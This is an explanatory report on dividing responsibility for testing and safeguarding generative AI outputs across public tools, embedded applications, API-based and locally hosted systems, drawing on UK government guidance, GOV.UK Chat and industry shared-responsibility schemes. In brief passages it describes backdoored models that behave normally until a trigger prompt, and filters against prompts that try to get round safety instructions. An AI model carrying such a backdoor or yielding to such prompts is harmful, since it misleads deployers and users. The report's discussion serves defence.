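# Who tests and safeguards generative AI outputs: responsibilities in public tools, embedded applications, API-based systems and locally run models

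## Why the way a model is used affects who can test it

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound or video by following patterns in the material its makers trained it on. The most familiar kind, the large language model, predicts, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next in a text. People usually use such a model through a system built around it. That system usually has a screen to type into, standing instructions and filters, and sometimes a store of documents. These parts often belong to different organisations.

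An organisation can use a model in four ways, called deployment modes. A public tool is a chatbot or web service open to anyone under the provider's standard terms. An embedded application is a generative feature inside a product the organisation already uses or buys, such as the assistant in an office suite. In an API-based system, the organisation builds its own application, which sends prompts through an application programming interface (API, a way for one program to call another) to a model run by someone else. In a locally developed or hosted system, the model runs on machines or private cloud space that the organisation controls.

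The way a model is used determines which parts of the system each team can access and therefore test. A team that wrote the standing instructions can change a line and measure how the answers change, while one that bought the finished product may only be able to ask it questions and examine the answers.

### One question on its way through a system

The UK government has published an unusually full account of one such system, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government services. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the application, which uses an API to call a model that the AI company Anthropic trained and that runs on Amazon's cloud service. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a record titled *GOV.UK Chat*, which describes the version that GDS tried on a limited group of app users before the launch. GDS launched the system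 in the GOV.UK phone app on 14 May 2026, as it announced in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

A user might type one of the record's example questions, "How do I apply for a UTR?", into the app (a UTR is the number the tax office uses to identify a taxpayer). An input filter then searches the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds any, the system rejects the question and tells the user. The filter is ordinary pattern-matching software that counts any unbroken run of characters with an @ in the middle and a dot after it as an email address.

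A question that passes goes to a router, where the language model sorts it by type (a greeting, a request for advice, a question that published guidance can answer) and picks a way of responding, as GDS explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A different model, Amazon's Titan, then turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system retrieves passages of GOV.UK guidance with similar numbers. The index holds about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages.

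Anthropic's model, Claude, then writes an answer using the question, the retrieved passages and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's builder gives the model ahead of the user's words. GDS instructs it to rely on GOV.UK guidance alone. An output filter then uses a language model to check the draft's tone and quality and whether it strays into giving advice. The user sees the draft only if it passes. Many systems end with a human reviewer. In GOV.UK Chat that reviewer is the user, who gets links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. GDS staff can read the stored questions and answers for 12 months, but only after the exchange has taken place.

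GDS can inspect and rewrite every part of this chain except the models. In July 2024, for example, the team decided to add the output filter because hostile testing had exposed problems that it did not believe better instructions could fix (*Output guardrails*, 2024). GDS does not train Claude, but it can watch for updates, test its outputs, and switch to another model if the results are disappointing. The user can change only the question, and can inspect only the answer and the pages it is based on.

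### The parties

For GOV.UK Chat, Anthropic is the developer, meaning the company or group that trains and releases a model. GDS is the deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use for its staff or the public. The user is the person who enters prompts and acts on the outputs. There is no supplier, meaning a company that sells an application with a model inside it, because GDS built the application itself.

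A company can hold more than one of these roles. According to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the service runs on the same language model as Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot (the model and chatbot share the name). Anthropic is both developer and supplier of the chatbot because it trained the model and decides which instructions and filters surround it. A taxpayer who asks the public chatbot the UTR question may reach the same model, but without GDS's router, index or output filter. Since Anthropic rather than GDS controls nearly everything around the model in the chatbot, the taxpayer could learn little about the chatbot's answers from test results for GOV.UK Chat.

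### Why outputs need testing at all

One successful test is weaker evidence for a language model than for conventional software, which mostly gives the same result for the same input. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes this deliberate randomness from unintended variation in the probabilities themselves. These differ between identical requests because other customers' requests in the same batch affect the calculation and because successive requests may run on different chips. The researchers recorded this variation by sending the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks.

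Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation without removing it, and the deployer may not have access to the setting. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not offer it, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). The researchers ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96% on every run, even though the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

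How much this matters depends on how often the user needs the answer to be right. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, most of them easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the team estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four attempts each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. These results probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because the team kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The pattern of failure is more useful to a deployer. In most of the groups where a strong model slipped, it had trouble with only one question and solved the other three every time. A good answer to one wording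 is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact found something similar with questions of public interest. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but others gave outdated figures or policies as current, or presented rules from one UK nation as if they applied in all four. A reader in another nation cannot tell from the wording of such an answer that the rules do not apply there.

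The other reason for testing is that false outputs look like true ones. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in December 2025, explains that models predict likely outputs, so what they produce tends to be plausible whether or not it is correct. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on sports events, a report on the risks of admitting Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters to a match at Aston Villa. The report said Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, and named the competition and the stage, but no such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported an interviewee's account that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke also found that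 the force had not properly validated all the material in the report.

The group had decided to ban away supporters eight days earlier, on 16 October, so the invented match did not cause the ban. But the group's chair meant to use the report to reconsider the decision from scratch, and a busy reader is less likely to check a claim that includes a precise date and a named competition.

A model that does well on general tests can still do badly at one organisation's task. The Home Office uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to summarise asylum interviews. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that 9% of the summaries in the department's pilot were inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group campaigns against this use of AI, but the figure is the Home Office's own. A general test of GPT-4o could not have produced this figure,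 because it depends on the transcripts, the department's instructions to the model and what a caseworker needs from a summary.

GDS also had to measure accuracy itself. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the system's answers rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, and credits both GDS's data scientists and better models. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many answers fail because they address only part of the question. A looser definition would have given the same answers a higher score, which is a good reason to check what "accurate" means before comparing two systems.

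### Testing the model, testing the application, checking an output

Three different activities are called testing, and confusing them causes much misplaced confidence. Model testing means giving chosen inputs to the model by itself. Kelly and colleagues did this, using no system prompt or search tool. Application testing means running the whole system, including its instructions, documents and filters, on the kind of question its users will ask. Output checking means comparing a single answer that someone intends to rely on against an independent source.

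(Official vocabulary varies. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK government testers, reserves "testing" for the whole system and calls the work on the model "evaluation".)

Suppose GOV.UK Chat retrieves the wrong page for the UTR question. Claude may summarise that page faithfully and still mislead the taxpayer. A test of the model alone would not find this fault, because it doesn't include the search. DSIT records that the GOV.UK Chat team keeps one test set of user questions with ideal answers to judge the final text, and another of user questions with correct labels to judge the router. When the overall score drops, these separate sets may help the team find which part is at fault.

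Application tests are also limited because they measure only how often answers are accurate. At 90% accuracy, one answer in ten falls short of GDS's standard, and a taxpayer can't know whether the answer on the screen is one of those unless someone checks it.

Models, applications and outputs differ in how easily outsiders can test them. Developers can examine a model from the inside and retrain it, whereas outsiders can usually test a closed model only by sending it prompts. Whoever assembled an application is best placed to test it, though a buyer can run trials from outside. Checking an output requires no access to the system, only the answer, a reliable source and some time, but finding the time is difficult. According to Open Rights Group, Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the asylum summaries that the tool generated between April and July 2026.

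### Control and responsibility

Members of Parliament held West Midlands Police to account even though nobody at the force could have examined or repaired the model behind Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence" on the information it received, including false information that AI had generated. The committee had also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not know of it at first. The chief constable told the committee in January that the force did not use AI, had to correct the record six days later, and had left the post by the time the committee reported. The inquiry concerned the police and the council, so the absence of findings about Microsoft is not evidence of what a supplier owes its customers.

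The case raises a question that applies to all four modes, which is whether a party that loses control over part of a system also loses responsibility for the result. There is some reason to think it does. Blaming an organisation for a fault it could neither see nor fix seems unfair and fairly useless, and may excuse the one party that could have fixed it. But the police chose the tool and chose to rely on its output, and checking West Ham's past fixtures would have exposed the error. *AI Insights* holds organisations responsible even when they use public tools, which they control least: "You're responsible for checking and controlling their output."

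That instruction is easy to follow when the output mentions a football match that anyone can look up, but much harder when the fault is an omission. To check whether a summary has dropped a fact from an asylum interview, a caseworker has to go back to the transcript, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

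## Identifying the deployment mode and what the organisation controls

The UK government's guidance for its own departments covers what they control in each deployment mode and who is responsible for the results. These topics are mostly in separate chapters, with control under security and responsibility under ethics, so a team deciding what to test has to compare the two.

### The three documents

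The UK Government (2024) published the oldest, the *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (His Majesty's Government), in January 2024. In February 2025 it replaced the Framework with the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025), which also covers other kinds of AI. The Framework's list of modes and the guidance on building systems moved to *AI Insights*, a separate series of technical articles, but the security advice on each mode stayed in the Playbook. This probably explains why two documents now in use sort the modes differently.

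The *AI Insights* article on generative AI is dated 18 December 2025. The only change in the *AI Insights* update log for that month is a new article on another subject, so the text may be older than that.

The Playbook had no new edition by August 2026, although Government Digital Service had promised regular updates in *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025). Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* includes a plan to rewrite the chapter on buying AI in April 2026. The nearest thing to a revision is the AI Knowledge Hub's *How-tos and resources*, a set of government web pages meant to "complement and update" the Playbook. In July 2026 the pages on security, governance and law were still labelled "draft from playbook", and the AI Knowledge Hub describes its content as a practical summary rather than authoritative guidance. Some newer draft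 advice reported in September 2026 was about the environmental impact of AI (Haslam, 2026, *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*). For questions of control and responsibility, the Playbook and *AI Insights* are still the texts to use, and the withdrawn Framework is worth reading where it goes into more detail.

### What an organisation controls in each mode

According to the UK Government's Playbook, an organisation using a public tool such as ChatGPT has "no control over the outputs" and little control over the inputs, so it has to rely on teaching staff what they may type. Staff must not enter official information unless the government has published it or cleared it for publication. The provider's licence and privacy terms apply, and may allow the provider to reuse prompts. The Playbook gives the example of OpenAI, which used text from the ChatGPT website to improve its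 models unless the user opted out.

Yet *AI Insights* makes organisations responsible for controlling that same output. Read literally, the two documents contradict each other, but they are compatible if "control" covers two things. The provider controls what appears on the screen, while the organisation controls how it is used, including whether staff may use the tool for a particular job and who reads the answer before it goes into a letter. The UK Government's Framework addressed this use by telling staff not to trust any factual information from such a service without a validated reference.

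For embedded applications, the Playbook tells buyers to learn how the product works underneath, and what the vendor has done about the risks, before adopting it. *AI Insights* adds that an assistant may be able to reach any file, website or database that its user can reach, and that updates tend to extend this access. For example, a personnel folder left open to all staff by mistake may have done little harm while nobody knew where to look, but an assistant that searches everything can find it.

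Nearly all the guidance on embedded applications concerns data. It doesn't tell buyers to test the assistant on their own work and count its mistakes, though *AI Insights* asks for thorough testing of generative AI in general. Organisations also don't always know that they have an embedded application. The Playbook warns about community-built extensions to ordinary software, and about transcription tools that join online meetings and silently upload the recording to an AI service. A single employee or meeting guest can introduce these without anyone deciding to buy them.

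An API gives the organisation much more control. Its own program can remove names from a prompt before sending it, block an answer that breaks a rule, and record every exchange. The prompt still goes to the provider, which may keep it temporarily (30 days for OpenAI when the Playbook came out).

The Framework described the work this involves in more detail than the Playbook. It listed tasks that a chatbot's own interface normally handles and that an organisation using an API has to take over: keeping the session and conversation history, and writing and maintaining the system prompt, which it called a meta-prompt. The application has to keep the history because the model itself retains nothing between requests. If a user follows up with "And if I work part-time?", the application has to send the earlier question and answer along with the new question, or the model will answer without them.

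An organisation that hosts a model privately has "complete control over the model and the data it consumes", according to the Playbook. But it also has to keep the model secure and up to date, maintain the machines or cloud space it runs on, and find people with the skills to do both.

An organisation that hosts its own model may be free to change any part of the system but unable to tell which part needs changing. The Playbook says that even an open-source generative model is mostly opaque. It also warns that someone may have tampered with a model's training data, and that such a model can seem to work normally until a particular prompt triggers the bad behaviour. The malware scanning on Hugging Face, a popular site for downloading models, cannot detect this kind of tampering.

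### Who answers for an output

The rules on accountability are the same for every deployment mode. Responsibility for any output or decision that an AI system makes or supports "always rests with the public organisation". The Playbook took this sentence unchanged from the Framework.

End-users are also responsible for outputs, and should check that what they use is accurate, does not discriminate or cause harm, and complies with the law and the provider's terms. The Framework's practical advice was that end-users should take responsibility for output that supported everyday tasks, such as drafting emails and reports. The equivalent line in the later Playbook is stricter because it is not limited to everyday tasks and covers decisions as well as outputs.

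Under the Playbook, the buying organisation should ensure that suppliers understand their liabilities, put the necessary protections in place and share all relevant information, and should set out the details in the contract. It should also name a senior responsible owner who is accountable for the use of AI in each project.

None of these passages assigns a particular test to anyone. The split of testing duties between modes is an inference from the government's statements that the organisation is responsible for every output and that it can change only some parts of the system. If both are true, it makes sense for the organisation to test the parts it can change. For the other parts, it can ask the supplier for evidence and test the system from outside. If neither gives it enough confidence, it should not use the system for that task.

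West Midlands Police had no means of examining the model behind Copilot, so a duty to test it would have achieved nothing. This is a reason not to require organisations to test everything regardless of what they control, although the same passages could be read that way if the organisation always answers for the output. Reducing an organisation's duties along with its control seems worse, because the tools it understands least would then get the least checking.

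The Playbook offers some support for the intermediate reading. It recognises that when a chatbot has to reply instantly, nobody can review each answer first, so it asks for human control at other stages, with full testing before deployment and regular checks of the live tool. So when one safeguard is impossible, it expects the organisation to make up for it with others. The Playbook applies this reasoning where speed rules out a safeguard, and extending it to cases where lack of access does so is a small further step.

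### Names that changed between documents

A team that looks up its system by name in these documents may read the wrong advice, because the documents classify public APIs differently. The Framework listed them as a separate mode, and the Playbook still does, but *AI Insights* groups them with public applications. That grouping is reasonable for data protection, since both send the organisation's text to an outside vendor. It is unhelpful for testing, because a team can write the system prompt and filter the answers with an API but not with a public chatbot.

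"Local development" is also easy to misread. In the Framework and in *AI Insights*, it means prototyping an idea on a workstation or a local network before building the real service. Developers often use a small model for this, with perhaps 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The Playbook's "privately hosted" model, by contrast, runs in cloud space the organisation owns and may support a live service. The Playbook also discusses running a model on a single machine, but does not recommend this for most live services. A team that runs its own live service and reads only about local development will miss the Playbook's warning that it must keep the model secure and up to date.

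*AI Insights* also has a category called "cloud solutions", for models that an organisation uses through its account with a large cloud company. These could be API-based or locally hosted, depending on the arrangement.

### Five questions that identify the mode

The government sorted the modes mainly by their security risks, but to plan testing, a team needs to know who holds each control. The three documents contain no checklist for this, but five questions cover most of the controls they describe. It is best to answer each with the name of a person or company, and to do so for one particular use of AI, because the same product can work differently in two departments.

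1. Who picks the model version? Whoever does this can keep the system stable long enough for test results to stay relevant. If a supplier can replace the model overnight, last month's results may describe a system that no longer exists.

2. Who writes the system prompt? This party can correct a fault that keeps recurring, such as summaries that leave out dates. Everyone else has to report the fault and wait.

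3. Who can filter prompts and outputs? *AI Insights* suggests checking prompts for abuse, for attempts to get round the model's safety instructions, and for personal information that the task does not need. To add such a check, a team must be able to intercept the text on its way to the model. A filter on outputs has to sit between the model and the user.

4. Who sees the logs? Without a record of prompts and answers, nobody can count errors in live use or find out what a complainant was told. The supplier may also have access, so the Playbook advises asking who can read the logs and for what purpose.

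5. Who can switch it off? The answer should cover how quickly this can happen and what staff will do instead. The Playbook calls for contingency plans to keep essential services going if an AI system has to stop.

If an outside company has the first four controls, the organisation is using a public tool or, if the service came as part of a product, an embedded application. If the organisation writes the system prompt, filters the text and keeps the logs, but sends its prompts to a model that another company runs, the system is API-based. If the organisation also runs the model and decides when to replace it, the system is locally hosted.

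The last question does less to separate the modes, because every organisation can at least tell its staff to stop using a tool.

### The same letter in four modes

Suppose a benefits office wants a model to summarise letters from claimants and draft replies. One claimant writes that her rent went up in March and her adult son moved out in April, and asks whether she has to pay anything back. The summary mentions the rent and leaves out the son. The office's usual answers to the five questions would be these:

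| Question | Public tool | Embedded application | API-based system | Locally hosted system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the model version? | Provider | Supplier | Office, from those the provider offers | Office |
| Who writes the system prompt? | Provider | Supplier, perhaps with some settings for the office | Office | Office |
| Who can filter prompts and outputs? | Provider | Supplier, perhaps with some settings for the office | Office, on top of the provider's own filters | Office |
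| Who sees the logs? | Provider; each user sees their own chats | Supplier, and the office if the product allows it | Office, and the provider while it keeps the data | Office |
| Who can switch it off? | Office can only block or forbid its use | Office, if the feature has a switch | Office | Office |

With a public tool, the office should never enter the letter, because it is unpublished official information. The office can still test the tool on an invented letter. A caseworker could also ask it for a general template about changes in a household and check the result against the published rules. But the office can't use the tool to summarise real letters, even if it performs well on invented ones.

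If the assistant is a feature of the office's existing software and the office is satisfied about where the data goes, caseworkers can put the letter in. Before relying on the summaries, the office could take a few dozen old letters, have experienced staff list the facts that matter in each, and count how many the assistant omits. The office can't rewrite the supplier's instructions, so if the assistant often misses changes in the household, it can report the problem and tell caseworkers to look for such changes themselves, or turn the feature off. The office should also sign in as an ordinary caseworker and ask about files that person has no reason to see, because a summary that includes details from another claimant's file would be worse than one that leaves something out.

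In an API-based system, the office can add a line to the system prompt telling the model to list every change in the household with its date, and then rerun the old letters. The office can also introduce its own faults. A filter that removes dates of birth for privacy might also remove the date the son left. If the claimant writes again in May and the application sends the model only the new letter, the draft reply may ask her for something she has already explained. The office has to look for these faults because nobody else can see its filter or its record of the correspondence.

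If the office hosts the model, it can also retrain the model on examples of good summaries or replace it, and it can keep every letter on its own systems. But the office has to install security fixes itself and find out where the model came from, and there may be no provider to call when something breaks. If the office's only complaint is that summaries omit household changes, adding a line to the system prompt might fix that with much less work.

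Whether a caseworker checks the reply against the original letter before it goes out may matter more than any of this. Checking it against the summary wouldn't reveal the omission, because both leave out the son. If the system sends replies automatically, the claimant could be told that she owes nothing and later find that she does. The Playbook's request for full testing before launch and regular checks afterwards would then apply whichever mode the office had chosen.

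### Cases that do not fit neatly

A chatbot under a business licence looks much like a public tool to the staff who use it, but the contract may be quite different. Discussing embedded products, the Framework observed that most enterprise licences assure customers of control over their data, although vendors may still keep some of it to monitor for abuse. Such an assurance could allow the benefits office to enter real letters, but it does not by itself let the office write the main system prompt or stop the provider from changing the model. For testing, the office is better off treating the chatbot as an embedded application, by asking the supplier for evidence and running its own trial. Whether the office can see the logs depends on the licence, so somebody should check before signing.

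Managed hosting platforms are harder to classify. These are cloud services, such as Amazon Bedrock, that let a customer choose from a range of models without setting up the machines. The Playbook discusses them under private hosting. It also mentions Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models in a private instance and does not retain the data. Those features concern privacy. If the model is closed, the office still can't inspect it or keep it running after the platform withdraws it, and it has the same testing duties as it would for an API-based system. This applies to GOV.UK Chat, which uses Claude through Amazon's cloud.

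If the office runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, on the same platform, the arrangement is much closer to local hosting. The office can keep a copy of the model and move it elsewhere. It also takes on more of the checking. The Playbook warns that these platforms do not guarantee the security and integrity of other companies' models.

No-code agent builders don't fit neatly into one deployment mode. An agent is a system in which a model carries out a series of steps, such as searching files and then sending an email. With a no-code builder, a caseworker can make one by writing instructions in a form and attaching documents. As with an embedded application, the supplier picks the models on offer and runs most of the filters. But the caseworker has written part of the system prompt, and nobody at the supplier knows what a good reply to a claimant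 looks like. The supplier should have evidence about the parts it built, and the office should test the caseworker's instructions and documents as it would test an application of its own.

The Framework advised that a model's responses must not automatically lead to destructive or irreversible actions, and that a person should review such actions first. An agent that drafts a reply for a caseworker to read meets that condition, but one that changes a claimant's record without approval may not. The office may not know the agent exists, because a caseworker can make one in an afternoon without buying anything. If that caseworker moves to another job, the agent may keep answering letters using last year's rules, so somebody else needs to know how to turn it off.

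## Giving each test and safeguard to one party

When two parties can apply the same safeguard, each may leave it to the other. A supplier may assume that the benefits office checks summaries for missing facts, while the office assumes that the supplier did so before selling the product. The obvious remedy is to assign each task to one party. Cloud companies, industry bodies and governments have published schemes for dividing the work, but many began with security, and few make anyone responsible for checking whether the answers are right.

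The more detailed schemes distinguish responsibility from accountability. Whoever is responsible for a task does the work, and whoever is accountable must answer for it if it isn't done. In the benefits office, caseworkers may be responsible for reading each draft reply, but their manager is accountable, because the manager decides how many letters each caseworker handles a day. Several people can share the reading, but if two people are accountable for it, each can wait for the other to make sure it happens.

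### Schemes that start from the mode

The cloud industry divided work between providers and customers long before generative AI. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. With platform as a service (PaaS), it builds an application from the provider's ready-made parts, and with software as a service (SaaS), it rents the finished application. The provider looks after more of the system with each step from IaaS to SaaS, and the customer looks after the rest. In 2023 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposed extending this split to generative AI.

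Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* divides responsibilities for the company's own products between Microsoft and its customers. For a finished product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft runs the application, including the model and the safety systems. When a customer builds on Microsoft's AI platform, the customer chooses the model, writes the prompts and is responsible for the application's safety systems, while Microsoft runs the underlying platform. In every arrangement, the customer sets the usage policies and decides who has access to what.

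Microsoft's scheme mainly covers security, but the company also expects customers to check outputs, even when they buy the finished product. It doesn't specify how many outputs to check or against what standard.

Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products because they require the least expertise and leave the customer with the least responsibility. That is reasonable advice for an office without engineers, although Microsoft sells these products. A finished product reduces the work of building and running the system, but somebody still has to compare the draft reply with the claimant's letter.

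Amazon Web Services' *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts an organisation's uses of AI into five scopes by how much of the model and its data the organisation owns. Scope 1 is a consumer application, such as a public chatbot that an employee uses for marketing ideas. Scope 2 is a business application with AI features, such as a scheduling product that drafts meeting agendas. In Scope 3, the organisation builds its own application on someone else's model. In Scope 4, it fine-tunes such a model by training it further on its own data. In Scope 5, it trains a model from scratch.

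The first three scopes closely match public tools, embedded applications and API-based systems. Local hosting fits less well, because AWS sorts by who trained the model rather than who runs it. If the benefits office downloads an open-weight model and runs it unaltered on its own machines, no scope describes this. The office would have to combine the advice for Scope 3 with its own plans for looking after the model.

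AWS's advice covers governance, law and privacy, risk management, controls and resilience. It does not give the office a way to check whether a summary is correct, but it does address access limits. A database can show different records to different employees, but a model has no built-in way to restrict information by user. The application therefore has to remove anything the caseworker may not see before the text reaches the model. Instructing the model not to reveal other claimants' details is a much weaker safeguard.

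### Schemes that start from the role

The Cloud Security Alliance's later *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) instead divides tasks among five roles. A model provider develops and distributes models, and an application provider builds products on them. An orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to an organisation's systems, a cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure, and an AI customer uses the result. Version 1.1 spreads 247 controls across these roles (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, July 2026).

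A company can hold several roles at once. The benefits office is an AI customer when it buys an assistant, and it also becomes an application provider when it builds its own application on an API. As it moves towards local hosting, it keeps its duties as a customer and takes on more.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* divides the control on output validation by role. The various providers should check outputs for adversarial patterns, failures and unwanted behaviour, and block or change them where necessary. The customer should examine whether those checks work. The customer also has more responsibility for human supervision, and should decide which outputs need a reviewer and assign one.

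The guidelines say all five roles should test regularly for bias, compare results across demographic groups and document the findings. Customers should also request the provider's fairness assessments and, for sensitive uses, commission outside audits. Bias can enter at any stage, so it makes sense for everyone to look for it. But a claimant who suspects unfair treatment could not learn from this control who is accountable. Under another control, organisations should identify a specific owner for each shared control, because the matrix does not name one.

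Most of the 247 controls concern security, though some address fairness and human supervision. None of the controls described here requires the benefits office to count how many household changes the assistant leaves out.

Japan also assigns responsibilities by role. The *AI Guidelines for Business*, which its communications and economy ministries first issued in 2024, address AI developers, AI providers and AI business users. The provider puts a model into a product or service, and the business user uses that product or service at work. The guidelines cover safety, fairness and security, and under them business users should stay within the uses the provider intended. An office that uses a general writing assistant to summarise benefits claims should therefore ask the provider whether this is an intended use.

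### Exactly one accountable party

The most ambitious scheme, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), combines modes and roles. It divides a system into five layers, which from top to bottom are business and usage, information, application, platform and model provider. It also defines eight roles, from model provider to user, and sets a rule of "exactly one accountable party per activity". The coalition is an industry project, and contributors to the text include Anthropic, Meta, IBM and Cisco.

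Its operating-model matrix combines the five layers with four kinds of service: finished applications, AI platforms, agent platforms, and rented infrastructure. Each of the 20 combinations has one entry for the customer and one for the provider. The customer's entry generally moves from "shared" to "customer-owned" as the customer takes on more of the system, while the provider's entry is always "provider-managed".

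The matrix contradicts itself under the definitions in its own legend. If an organisation runs its application on rented machines, the matrix labels the application layer both "customer-owned", which means the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls, and "provider-managed", which means the provider owns and operates it. The appendix makes better sense of this by dividing the layer, so that the customer owns the application and the provider looks after access to the infrastructure beneath it.

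For a team that wants to know who is accountable, the component tables in the appendix are more useful than the matrix. The main tables have 17 rows, each with a single accountable party. The organisation using the system is accountable for staff training, usage policies and access management. The application developer is accountable for the application's safety systems and data connections, and the model provider for content filtering and the safety of the model. In an API-based system, the benefits office is the application developer, so it is accountable for the filters it adds, and the model provider is accountable for those already built in.

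Some of these assignments are less convincing. The tables make the model provider accountable for fine-tuning even though the application developer does the work. If the benefits office retrains an open-weight model, the original developer may never find out. The coalition's description of rented infrastructure is more sensible because it makes the customer fully accountable for the model's behavior.

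The coalition also wants evidence for each assignment. A model provider should supply at least a model card (a short account of the model's origin, test results and intended use), documentation of the training data, bias evaluations, the results of adversarial testing and a list of components. A cloud provider should supply an independent security audit, a summary of attempts to break in, and commitments on how it handles incidents. The seller of a finished AI product should supply whatever evidence applies to the parts it uses.

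The benefits office could copy these lists into a tender, but the table of evidence by layer names two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers, so a buyer can't tell from it which party must provide which document. The table doesn't strictly contradict the rule of one party, which applies to activities rather than whole layers.

A larger gap is that none of the 17 components covers whether the answers are correct. The coalition does ask model providers to validate performance and customers on AI platforms to evaluate the model, but a supplier could hand over everything on the lists without ever having tested its product on a letter about a change in household.

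The four industry schemes correspond to the deployment modes roughly as follows:

| Deployment mode | AWS | Microsoft | Coalition for Secure AI | Office's role under the Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tool | Scope 1 | Finished software (SaaS) | AI-SaaS | AI customer |
| Embedded application | Scope 2 | Finished software (SaaS) | AI-SaaS | AI customer |
| API-based system | Scope 3, or Scope 4 if fine-tuned | Platform (PaaS) | AI-PaaS | AI customer and application provider |
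| Locally hosted system | Scope 4 or 5; none for an unaltered model | Infrastructure (IaaS) | IaaS | AI customer and application provider, plus platform and infrastructure roles for whatever it runs itself |

The cloud categories group public tools with embedded applications, so both get the same division of duties. The Coalition for Secure AI, for instance, lists both ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot as AI-SaaS. The provider may run the same share of the system in both cases, but a business customer can negotiate a contract or at least choose between suppliers' terms, while an employee with a free account usually just accepts the terms offered. The coalition partly accounts for this difference in a separate table for staff who use outside AI services on their own initiative, where the employer is accountable for writing the rules and detecting unauthorised use.

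### What governments add on output quality

Singapore's government has done the most to extend this work from security to whether applications give good answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) proposes allocating responsibility by how much control each party has, following the cloud industry's example. The split may need to differ between closed and open-weight models, it notes, because deployers have different levels of control over them. It leaves the industry, led by model developers, to work out the details gradually.

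A year later, AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) identified a problem with that starting point, which was that much of the testing at the time covered the safety of models, not the reliability of whole applications. The pilot paired 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) used the pilot's lessons in its voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

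The Starter Kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and attacks through prompts. Testers first judge the outputs of the whole application, then examine components such as filters and document search to find the cause of any failure. The guide applies only to testing before launch and doesn't divide the tests between a supplier and its customer.

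IMDA's guidance does help settle who should own some of the tests. It recommends public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for several risks, but none for biased decisions or data leaks. What counts as fair depends on which facts ought to influence the decision, and what counts as a leak depends on which records the application can reach, so the benefits office can't judge either from a developer's general score. IMDA also rejects a universal pass mark and leaves each organisation to set its own.

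The other governments' documents are less useful for dividing work between companies. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 600-1, a list of suggested actions for managing the risks of generative AI. It covers output quality, including "confabulation", its term for confidently stated false content. It groups the actions under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and labels them with the kinds of work involved, but a buyer and supplier would still have to decide who carries out each action.

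Bregkou found that the NIST documents fully cover only 18 of the 247 controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix. As she recognises, this count is a poor measure of the documents' quality, because NIST wrote them as a guide to managing risk and left much of the security detail to its other publications.

New Zealand's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service: GenAI* (2025) is organised by topic, including false outputs, bias and security. It gives agencies things to consider but does not divide up the tasks. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency organises its *AI technical standard* (2025) by stages in a system's life, from design through monitoring to retirement. Its separate *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, in the version that took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to name an accountable owner for each use of AI within its scope. The industry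 schemes mostly do not identify a particular official inside the organisation. If the matrix lists only "customer", the legal team, the IT department and the caseworkers' manager can each leave the task to the others.

### A matrix for the benefits office

The benefits office can use two rules to decide who is responsible for each test or safeguard. A task that concerns one part of the system goes to whoever can change that part. A task that depends on the office's own letters, claimants or staff goes to the office, even if a supplier does some of the work. If the rules conflict, the second takes priority.

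In the table, "provider" means the company that runs the public tool. General harm tests cover harmful outputs, such as abuse or dangerous instructions, that any user could get from the model or finished product.

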